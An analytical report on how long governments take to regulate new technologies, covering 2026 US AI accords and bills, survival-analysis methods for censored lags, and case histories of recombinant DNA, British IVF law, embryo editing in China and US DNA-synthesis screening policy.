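Soft law still deserves attention. In 2024, Flankova and colleagues reviewed 103 studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found that the programmes can improve results when they have clear objectives, independent monitoring and meaningful sanctions. This suggests asking of any programme whether someone outside the company checks compliance and what the company loses if it doesn't comply.

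In June 2026 a US executive order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September the White House announced a second order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*) describes the vice president's remarks that day as favouring working with the companies over regulating them.

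Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

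The accord partly meets the condition about outside checks, since it will use outside auditors. But Stan notes that the auditors are not bound to finish by any date, and the pledges are voluntary, so companies have no legal duty to meet the deadlines. A company that missed them would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's goodwill, which may be a strong incentive for a company that sells to the government.

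Soft law cannot end the total lag under the definition of T2, but a government's own guideline or accord can still set T1. Where companies change their behaviour in response to soft law, a dataset should record the soft-law date separately. Otherwise, a country that persuaded every developer to submit to testing would look the same in the data as one that did nothing.

### Why a bill does not stop the clock

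By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ in how much they would require. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste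 Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

None of these detailed proposals obliges a developer to do anything, and most bills never become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September. Two days earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

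A bill may also change so much that its first date is of little use for measuring lag. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), published on 4 June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version of 23 July, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The latest version would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. A researcher who dated the response to June would have recorded one whose effect on state law the sponsor reversed within six months.

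That effect matters because the states have gone further than Congress. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, 1,128 days after ChatGPT's release. The United States therefore has a completed lag of about three years for rules on frontier models if state law counts, but a right-censored lag of more than four years if only federal legislation does.

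A law's measures can also take effect long after it passes. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the president had signed it on 4 December 2026, those measures would have applied from June 2028, five and a half years after ChatGPT's release and six months after the EU's postponed duties.

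## How can the lag be averaged when many responses have not come?

In early December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI models, so this lag is right-censored. An average that leaves out such cases is too short because slow responses are the most likely to be missing. A ten-year lag can be observed only for technologies that are at least ten years old, so the newer technologies in a study contribute only short lags to the average.

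Epidemiologists have the same problem with the incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms. While an epidemic is growing, many people have been infected recently, and those with long incubation periods have no symptoms yet, so they aren't yet counted. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for COVID-19 in early 2020. Correcting for the missing cases raised the mean incubation period from 3.49 days to 4.69, and the quarantine needed to catch 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

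### Ten invented cases

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, including those that have not ended. Medical researchers use it to study the time until a patient dies or relapses. When it is applied to regulatory lag, a technology "survives" until a government responds to it.

Suppose a researcher follows ten technologies, each from its own T0, until the study ends. Six got a binding rule, after 5, 9, 10, 24, 31 and 62 months. The other four still have none after 13, 37, 61 and 97 months, so they are right-censored.

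The six finished lags have a median of 17 months, halfway between 10 and 24. This is too low an estimate for all ten, because three of the four unfinished lags have already lasted more than twice that long. Even if all four technologies got a rule tomorrow, the median of the ten lags would be about 27.5 months, and longer waits could only raise it.

In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses each unfinished case for as long as someone has observed it. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the method for cancer researchers. It estimates the survival curve, S(t), which is the probability that a case still has no response t months after T0. The curve starts at 1 and falls at each response:

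S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

Here tⱼ is the month of the j-th response, dⱼ is the number of responses in that month, and nⱼ is the number of cases still waiting and under observation just before that month. The fraction dⱼ / nⱼ is the chance that a case still waiting just before month tⱼ gets its response that month. The calculation for the ten cases follows.

| Month | Event | Cases waiting just before | Multiply by | Share still without a rule |
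| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Rule | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 9 | Rule | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 10 | Rule | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 13 | Observation ends | 7 | – | 70% |
| 24 | Rule | 6 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 31 | Rule | 5 | 4/5 | 47% |
| 37 | Observation ends | 4 | – | 47% |
| 61 | Observation ends | 3 | – | 47% |
| 62 | Rule | 2 | 1/2 | 23% |
| 97 | Observation ends | 1 | – | 23% |

The median lag is 31 months, the first point at which the curve is at 50% or lower. An unfinished case doesn't lower the curve when it drops out, but it makes each later response lower the curve by more. At first each case carries 10% of the total. When one case drops out at 13 months, its 10% is split equally among the six that remain, so the rule at 24 months lowers the curve by 11.7 points instead of 10.

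The estimate of 31 months assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how soon they would get a rule, which Clark and colleagues call uninformative censoring. In the example, this means that the technology last seen at 13 months has the same prospects as the six that the researcher followed for longer. The assumption fails if governments respond to newer technologies faster than they did to older ones. It also fails if the researcher stops checking a technology because nobody talks about it any more, since legislators have probably lost interest too.

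With only ten cases, the curve is also very uncertain. The usual formula for its standard error gives a 95% range of 14% to 79% for the share still without a rule at month 31. The end of the curve is even less reliable, because the drop from 47% to 23% at month 62 comes from a single response when only two cases were left. For this reason, Clark and colleagues suggest that it may be sensible to cut the plot off before the end of follow-up. The curve never reaches zero, so calculating a mean lag requires a further assumption about what happens after month 97.

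### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a response comes, given that none has come yet. If this rate is constant, a researcher can estimate it by dividing the number of responses by the total waiting time across all cases, finished and unfinished. The six finished cases account for 141 months in total and the unfinished ones for 208, so the estimate is 6/349, or 0.0172 a month. A technology without a rule would then have about a 19% chance of getting one within the next year, however long it had already gone without one.

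With a constant hazard *h*, the survival curve is S(t) = e^(−*h*t). The median is ln 2 / *h*, or about 40 months, and the mean is 1 / *h*, or about 58 months. Unlike Kaplan–Meier, this method can give a mean, but only by assuming that the hazard never changes and that every technology eventually gets a rule.

The example gives some reason to doubt that the hazard is constant. In the first 12 months, the cases had three responses over a combined 108 months of waiting, or 2.8% a month. Afterwards they had three over 241 months, or 1.2% a month. A constant hazard averages the two periods, so it predicts that 19% of cases get a rule in the first year, when 30% did. This is why its median is later than the Kaplan–Meier median. With only three responses in each period, though, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

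Other hazard shapes may suit governments better. Clark and colleagues describe hazards that rise steadily, fall steadily, or rise and then fall. The third seems plausible for legislation, because drafting takes time and political attention eventually moves elsewhere. But estimating these shapes takes more data, and six responses are hardly enough to estimate a constant hazard. The relative error of that estimate is roughly 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of responses, so it is about 41% with six responses and 20% with 25. Adding cases that have no response yet barely reduces it.

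All these calculations take the list of cases and their dates as given. If the researcher chose the cases badly, the formulas will give an answer that looks precise but is wrong.

### Choosing only technologies that got a law

A researcher looking for historical examples will probably start with famous laws and look up the invention behind each one, so every case in the sample will have a response. The Kaplan–Meier estimator can't correct for this, because it can only account for technologies still without a response if they are in the sample. Technologies that never got a law are also easier to forget, especially if they did little harm or few people bought them.

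Drug safety lets us compare the two ways of choosing cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal, but their sample leaves out drugs that were never withdrawn, even if doctors have linked them to the same harm for thirty years.

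Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, started instead with 548 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1975 to 1999. They looked up which ones later received a black box warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. By 2000 this had happened to 56 of them (10.2%). The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 20% over 25 years. The raw share is about half as large because it counts a drug approved in 1998 as safe after barely two years on sale.

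The remedy is to list every case eligible for the study before looking up any responses. Such a list is called a sampling frame. New technologies have no official register like the one for drugs, so a researcher might instead use every entry in a magazine's annual lists of important inventions for the chosen years. Those lists reflect what the editors found exciting, but the editors couldn't have known which inventions governments would regulate.

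### Recent cases and false acceleration

Suppose that half of all technologies get a rule after two years and half after ten, and that this never changes. At the end of 2026, all the technologies from 2010 have their rules, and their average lag is six years. Of those from 2020, only the half with two-year lags have rules, so the average is two years. A graph of average finished lag by year of invention would make governments appear to respond three times as fast to technologies from 2020 as to those from 2010, although their speed had not changed.

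Grouping the cases by the year of the rule also biases the average. The rules that arrive in 2026 cover technologies from 2024 and from 2016. If four times as many technologies appeared in 2024 as in 2016, four fifths of these lags are two years long, and the average is 3.6 years instead of the six it would be with equal numbers. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias. It makes the delay look shorter when new cases are becoming more common and longer when they are becoming rarer. They recommend starting from the first event, here the technology's appearance, and following cases forward.

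Comparing cases over equal observation periods avoids both errors. In the example, half of the technologies from 2010 had a rule within two years, and so did half of those from 2020. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs this way, before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up approvals. With up to sixteen years of follow-up, the rate of new black box warnings and withdrawals was 21.2 per 100 drugs approved before the law and 26.7 per 100 approved after it.

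However, equal periods have to be short to include recent technologies, and a comparison of the first two years can't show whether the slow half now takes eight years instead of ten. For drugs, longer observation did reveal later responses. Lasser and colleagues found that half of the warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of approval. The Hospitalist reports that in the team's later study, of 748 drugs approved up to 2009, half of the warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years. The difference is partly because the seven-year figure also includes withdrawals, which tend to come early.

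A dataset that contains only finished cases is hard to correct afterwards. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, on HIV surveillance in Europe, explains that analysts cannot estimate a delay from such data without assuming something about its trend over time, for example that there is none. The need for this assumption makes such data a poor basis for studying whether regulatory lags are shrinking.

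### One law that ends several lags

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, 976 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and 872 days after it released GPT-4. The lag for GPT-4 is shorter only because GPT-4 was released 104 days later and the same rule ended both lags. A model released on 1 August 2025 would have had a lag of one day. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* suggests that this effect, together with the end of its study period, probably explains the acceleration in its own data.

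Kaplan–Meier assumes that responses occur independently, so it treats the two lags as separate evidence of how fast the EU acts. Suppose that in the ten invented cases, one law had produced the responses at 5, 9 and 10 months, for three products released within five months of each other. Counting that law once instead of three times leaves eight cases and raises the Kaplan–Meier median from 31 months to 62.

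Someone who wants to know how long a typical product goes without a rule should count all three products instead of counting each law once. The estimate can then stay at 31 months, but its margin of error needs to be wider. The usual remedy is to calculate the uncertainty with clustered errors, which treat related cases as a group. One way to obtain them is to repeatedly draw whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculate the median each time, and see how much it varies.

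Grouping cases by law is difficult because nobody knows which law will end an unfinished case. Grouping by government is usually better, and it also accounts for anything that affects all of a government's laws, such as a slow parliament. But a study of four governments then has only four groups, too few for clustered standard errors to be reliable. The researcher can at least recalculate the result leaving out each government in turn, and then each law.

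Related cases can end years apart. Lasser and colleagues found that the heart drug timolol received a warning about stopping treatment abruptly in 1983, and the related drugs metoprolol and atenolol received the same warning in 1985 and 1987. These warnings probably did not come from three separate discoveries of the danger. The study also counted repeated warnings for one drug as separate events, so its 56 affected drugs produced 81 events.

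### Cases that will never need a rule

Most drugs never need to be withdrawn. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that only 22 of the 528 drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 came off the market. The survival curve for withdrawal therefore levels off far above 50%, so there is no median lag for approved drugs as a whole. Likewise, many technologies are harmless or already covered by adequate law, and a long wait for a new rule on one of them doesn't mean that the government is slow.

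The constant-hazard method is especially sensitive to such cases because it counts all their waiting time. If the technology last seen at 97 months will never need a rule, removing it from the ten cuts the constant-hazard median from 40 months to 29 but leaves the Kaplan–Meier median at 31. A cure model, named after patients whose disease will not return, estimates both the share of cases that will never get a response and how quickly the others will get one. Observation must continue long after responses have largely stopped, because otherwise slow cases look the same as those that will never get a response.

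Removing technologies afterwards because they are still unregulated, and so seem not to have needed a rule, repeats the original error of averaging only finished cases. It would be better for someone who doesn't know what the government later did to judge need using evidence from near T0, such as whether existing law covered the technology.

In other cases, a company withdraws its product or a newer technology replaces it before any rule arrives. Statisticians call these events competing risks because they prevent the event of interest. Kaplan–Meier treats them as ordinary censoring, as if a rule might still come. As *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains, researchers have interpreted the result as the chance of the event in an ideal world without the other outcomes. That interpretation is valid only if the outcomes are independent, an assumption that nobody can test,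 according to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*.

The cumulative incidence function avoids this problem by estimating the share of all cases that have had a response by a given time. At each response, it adds dⱼ / nⱼ multiplied by the share of cases that had neither outcome just before. Suppose the technologies last seen at 13 and 37 months had been abandoned then. Kaplan–Meier would still imply that 77% of technologies get a rule by month 62, but the cumulative incidence is 65%, with another 20% abandoned and 15% still waiting. The 65% needs careful reading as a measure of how quickly governments act, because a government can also improve its record by waiting until a technology is abandoned.

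### Dates known only to the year

If a technology appeared in 1998 and a rule took effect in 2001, subtracting the years gives a lag of three years. The true lag could be anything from just over two years (December 1998 to January 2001) to almost four (January 1998 to December 2001). This error matters little for a lag of forty years, but for a modern AI system it may be larger than the lag. If both events happened in the same year, we can't tell from the years alone which came first.

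Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing an uncertain date with the midpoint of its range, because this can bias the result. They recommend interval censoring, which uses the earliest and latest possible dates and allows for any date between them. *Time between Symptom Onset, Hospitalisation and Recovery or Death*, a study of Belgian COVID-19 patients, treated a recorded delay of *x* days as lying within half a day of *x*, then checked the results using a full day on either side. For lags recorded in whole years, the equivalent wider range is one year on either side.

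Many of the standard curves, including the constant hazard, allow only positive times, so they can't represent a negative lag, where the rule came before the capability. Charniga and colleagues suggest distributions that accept negative values. For regulatory lag, it may be clearer to report the share of cases that a rule already covered at T0 and then estimate the wait for the others.

Interval censoring deals with uncertainty about when an event happened, but a researcher may also be unsure which event to use. The lag for American civil aviation is about 12 years if measured from the first airline and about 22 if measured from the first flight. With three plausible definitions of T0 and two of T2, a study has six possible results, and it should report all six. Each calculation should apply the same pair of definitions to every case. Otherwise the researcher could choose an early date for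 one technology and a late one for another to get the average they wanted.

### A protocol for a sound study

1. Choose the list of technologies, the years and the governments before looking up any responses. Include every technology that meets the written criteria.
2. Define T0, T1 and T2 in advance, with any plausible alternatives. Have two people date each case separately, and record the earliest and latest possible date for each event.
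3. Keep every unfinished case, with the day on which someone last checked it. Record abandoned products, rules that already applied at T0, and rules that governments later postponed or repealed.
4. Plot separate curves for the recognition, response and total lags, and print the number of cases still waiting beneath each. Use cumulative incidence where a case can end without a response.
5. Test for acceleration only over equal periods of observation.
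6. Group related cases when calculating errors, and repeat the analysis without each law in turn. Aim for at least 25 independent responses, which would bring the error in a constant hazard down to about 20%.
7. Report the result for every pair of definitions, and publish the data and code so that others can add the responses that arrive later.

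## How long did governments take to respond to biotechnology?

Biotechnology suits the three-date method because scientists published their results in journals and governments responded with dated guidelines and laws. The four histories in this section are famous cases, so their average lag would be a poor estimate for biotechnology as a whole. They show which part of each lag took longest and who the rules did not cover in the meantime.

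### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined pieces of DNA from different sources, making what is called recombinant DNA, and got bacteria to copy it. Their paper came out in November 1973, which is T0 here. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA from two different viruses a year earlier but had not put the result into a living cell.

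Scientists themselves asked for a moratorium. Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and *Science* published their open letter making the request on 26 July. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that the letter covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many researchers protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

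The letter cannot be T1 because its signatories were not a public body. On 7 October 1974 the US government set up a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to assess the hazards and devise guidelines. The recognition lag was therefore 11 months. The committee first met immediately after the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, discussed how to resume the work safely. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the conference led to the NIH guidelines of 1976. NIH issued them on 23 June, two years and seven months after T0.

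The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response "remarkably swift". Recognition was fast largely because the people doing the experiments understood the danger and the government already relied on them for advice. They also had a head start, because the first credible warning came before T0, in 1971, when colleagues objected to Berg's planned experiment with a monkey tumour virus.

The guidelines bound only funded research because NIH awards grants and has no general power to regulate. It could cut off funding to a university that broke the rules, but a company that took no NIH money was free to ignore them. Boyer co-founded one such company, Genentech, in 1976. Stanford had already applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have extended the guidelines to industry,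 but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass an ordinance in 1977 that applied to every laboratory in the city.

The federal government issued a policy for industry, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, on 26 June 1986. It divided the products of genetic engineering among the agencies responsible for drugs, pesticides and agriculture. The total lag was therefore two years and seven months for a university laboratory with a federal grant, and twelve years and seven months for a company.

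Even the longer figure needs careful interpretation, because the framework mostly explained how existing statutes applied. The Food and Drug Administration had approved Genentech's human insulin in 1982 under ordinary drug law, so that law protected patients from the start. The first new regulation written for engineered organisms came in 1987, when the Department of Agriculture issued one for those that might be plant pests.

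### In vitro fertilisation in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe had spent a decade developing the method. For research on embryos, rather than treatment, T0 is 1969, when Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs outside the body.

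The Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical research, had a chance to respond before the birth. In 1971 it turned down Edwards and Steptoe's application for a long-term grant, partly on ethical grounds, but they carried on with private donations. The refusal had the same weakness as the NIH guidelines, because a funder has little control over people who can find money elsewhere.

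The government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982, four years after Louise Brown's birth, and the committee reported in July 1984. It recommended a licensing authority with legal powers and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days. Parliament enacted both in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law on 1 November 1990. The licensing system began on 1 August 1991, 13 years after the birth. Dating T1 from the report instead of the committee's appointment would move two years from the response lag to the recognition lag.

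Most of the delay after 1984 came from disagreement about research on embryos. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill that would have banned such research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of parliamentary time. The government published a consultation paper in 1986 and a white paper in 1987 before it introduced its own bill. Meanwhile, clinics followed a voluntary licensing scheme that the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up in 1985.

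Parliament could move faster when it agreed. The Warnock report also recommended banning commercial surrogacy agencies. In January 1985 newspapers reported that a woman had been paid to carry a baby for a couple, and by July Parliament had banned the agencies. The two laws came from the same report, so the five-year difference between them is probably due more to politics than to drafting.

### Heritable embryo editing

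In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV needs to infect cells. The girls may pass the changes on to any children they have.

In 2003, 15 years before the birth of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, China's Ministry of Health prohibited genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproductive purposes. The prohibition was part of its technical norms for assisted reproduction, which were written for fertility clinics and carried no criminal penalty of their own. He was on unpaid leave from his university and had raised his own funds, and a court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical-review documents.

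The lag's length and sign depend on which rule is counted. The 2003 norms came about 15 years before the births, so their lag is about −15 years. The first enforcement came 13 months after the announcement, in December 2019, when the court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, an offence already in the criminal code. China's new Civil Code, which requires medical research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, health and ethics, took effect on 1 January 2021, a lag of two years and one month. An amendment to the criminal law followed on 1 March 2021, a lag of two years and three months. It made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

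T0 is debatable as well. In April 2015 a Chinese team published the first attempt to edit human embryos, using ones that could not develop into babies. Counting from then adds more than three and a half years to each positive lag. It also gives the United States a lag of eight months, although its response came almost three years before the births. In December 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial that involved heritable changes to an embryo.

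Britain's lag for embryo editing is about −27 years. The 1990 act that came so late for IVF also barred treatment licences from authorising changes to the genetic structure of any cell in an embryo. The clause shows foresight because it describes the capability itself. The Chinese norms described it too, and He Jiankui went ahead anyway, so a negative lag shows only that a rule already existed, not that anyone could stop the work.

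### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can buy DNA made to order by sending a sequence to a synthesis company. In July 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from fragments bought this way. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) point out in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that virologists had produced poliovirus from cloned DNA since 1981. Unlike those virologists, the 2002 team needed no material from a real virus, only a published sequence and commercial fragments. Screening is meant to catch such orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is.

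Congress outlawed the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus in December 2004, before anyone had the capability. The crime is punishable by 25 years to life, although everyone accepted at the time that making the virus would be very difficult. In January 2018 a Canadian team published the synthesis of horsepox, a close relative, using a method that would probably work for smallpox. The law therefore has a lag of about −13 years. Acting early had a drawback, because the law covers viruses that share more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably includes the one used in the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the law.

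For screening, T1 is December 2006, when the same advisers reported on the synthesis of dangerous pathogens. Six months earlier, a *Guardian* reporter had ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. The advisers recommended making screening standards mandatory and requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow them. A working group of officials preferred voluntary guidance because it would be easier to update than a law and would need no regulatory apparatus.

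The Department of Health and Human Services issued that guidance in October 2010, on the 12th according to Epstein and colleagues or the 13th according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). It asked companies to check customers and to look for stretches of 200 base pairs, or DNA letters, that matched a regulated pathogen better than anything else. Officials began a review in 2018, dropped it and started again in 2020. Although the guidance was supposed to be easy to update, the first update took 13 years, appearing in October 2023. It reduced the stretch to 50 letters and added RNA and single-stranded DNA.

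People disagree about how well the voluntary system worked. The J. Craig Venter Institute, which does genomics research, reported in 2015 that most companies complied. But in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply fragments from which someone could rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, replied that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories and that its members had screened them correctly. If so, the test does not show that a stranger could have bought the same fragments.

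The White House introduced the first funding requirement in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, announced on 29 April 2024. The framework only encouraged companies to screen, but it required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from companies that followed it. Parts of it were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered a replacement.

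Sources disagree about what the order did to the framework in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues say the order rescinded it, while ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, says agencies "will revise or replace" it. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they didn't know which rules applied. A dataset that used April 2025 as T2 would record a completed lag of almost 23 years, although the requirement may have lasted little more than a week.

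The replacement was due in August 2025 and appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must not run a job until a verified screener has authorised it. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, more than 25 years after the poliovirus paper.

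Buyers who use private money are still exempt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes other weaknesses that biosecurity experts see in the policy. Esvelt thinks an attacker could split a sequence into pieces shorter than 50 letters and order them from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, although many older ones are in use. It is also unclear whether NIST will have the money for its part.

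Two bills would extend screening to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The House bill was introduced on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term. The European Commission proposed a similar duty for all sellers in the EU in December 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

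Mehta and Hopkins also count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022, and conclude that policy has accelerated dramatically. The 18 include letters from members of Congress, strategy documents and bills that have not passed. Only the 2024 framework set a condition that buyers had to meet. The lag for private buyers has kept growing even as attention to screening has increased.

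AI-designed proteins are a newer capability, so they need their own T0. In October 2025, scientists from Microsoft and several other organisations showed that AI could help redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening tools missed them. After a software patch, the tools missed 3% of the malicious orders in a second test. The companies' fix took far less time than any of the rules did, but it doesn't end the regulatory lag because it is not a government response.

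### Who the early rules left out

The table uses the main T0 from each history. Where an early rule bound only some users, a separate row gives the lag for the others.

| Case | T0 | T1 | T2 | Recognition lag | Response lag | Total lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, US, NIH-funded research | Nov 1973 | Oct 1974 | Jun 1976 | 11 months | 1 year 8 months | 2 years 7 months |
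| Recombinant DNA, US, industry | Nov 1973 | Oct 1974 | Jun 1986 | 11 months | 11 years 8 months | 12 years 7 months |
| IVF, Britain | Jul 1978 | Jul 1982 | Aug 1991 | 4 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| Embryo editing, China, clinic norms | Nov 2018 | 2003 | 2003 | about −15 years | 0 | about −15 years |
| Embryo editing, China, specific crime | Nov 2018 | 2003 | Mar 2021 | about −15 years | about 17 years | 2 years 3 months |
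| DNA orders, US, federally funded buyers | Jul 2002 | Dec 2006 | Oct 2027 (scheduled) | 4 years 5 months | 20 years 10 months | 25 years 3 months |
| DNA orders, US, all buyers | Jul 2002 | Dec 2006 | None yet | 4 years 5 months | about 20 years so far | over 24 years so far |

In all four cases, the government knew about the technology long before it had a specific rule covering everyone who used it. The shortest gap was nine years, for IVF. Better monitoring of the science would have saved at most about four years in any of the four cases.

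The early controls also had similar gaps, because each applied only to people the authorities already funded or regulated. NIH could set terms for its grantees, and China's health ministry could set them for clinics. The people who mattered most were often outside these groups: Genentech; Edwards and Steptoe, who had private donors; He Jiankui, who used his own funds; and today, anyone who buys DNA without a federal grant. A funding condition is quick to write because it needs no new statute, but it binds only those who accept the funding.

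None of these technologies had caused a disaster by the time governments began to address it, which counts against the idea that officials always wait for one. But the lack of a disaster may also help explain why binding rules took so long, since legislators had no victims to cite.

### Asilomar in a commercial field

The scientists who stopped work in 1974 did so under unusually favourable conditions, though people often cite the Asilomar conference as proof that a field can restrain itself before anything goes wrong. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on the same funders and journals. A laboratory that paused lost a few months of research, but its rivals paused too, and nobody had a product to withdraw from sale. Outside pressure also helped, because members of Congress were already interested and lawyers at the conference warned the scientists that they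 could be liable for accidents.

The agreement also covered less than its reputation suggests. The historian Matthew Cobb points out that the conference did not discuss commercialisation or biological weapons. Stanford had already filed its patent application, and the Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA in a huge secret weapons programme.

DNA synthesis companies have also tried to set their own rules for screening orders. Screening is expensive because human experts have to examine suspicious matches, and as the price of DNA falls, it takes up a growing share of each sale. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper check without expert review. Critics said it was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months. That November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol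 kept human review.

Commercial firms can agree on a demanding standard, at least when they fear for the reputation of the whole industry, but they can't make other firms follow it. NTI notes that the preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Leaders of some American DNA manufacturers have therefore asked Congress to make screening compulsory, in an open letter presented in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined the request.

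## How long does a rule take to write, and what do drones show?

Political disagreement can delay a binding rule for years, as it did with IVF in Britain, but writing the rule also takes time. Writing time is easiest to study in the United States, because federal agencies write most of the detailed law and publish dated drafts. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites estimates that more than 90% of modern American laws are agency rules.

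### From statute to compliance date

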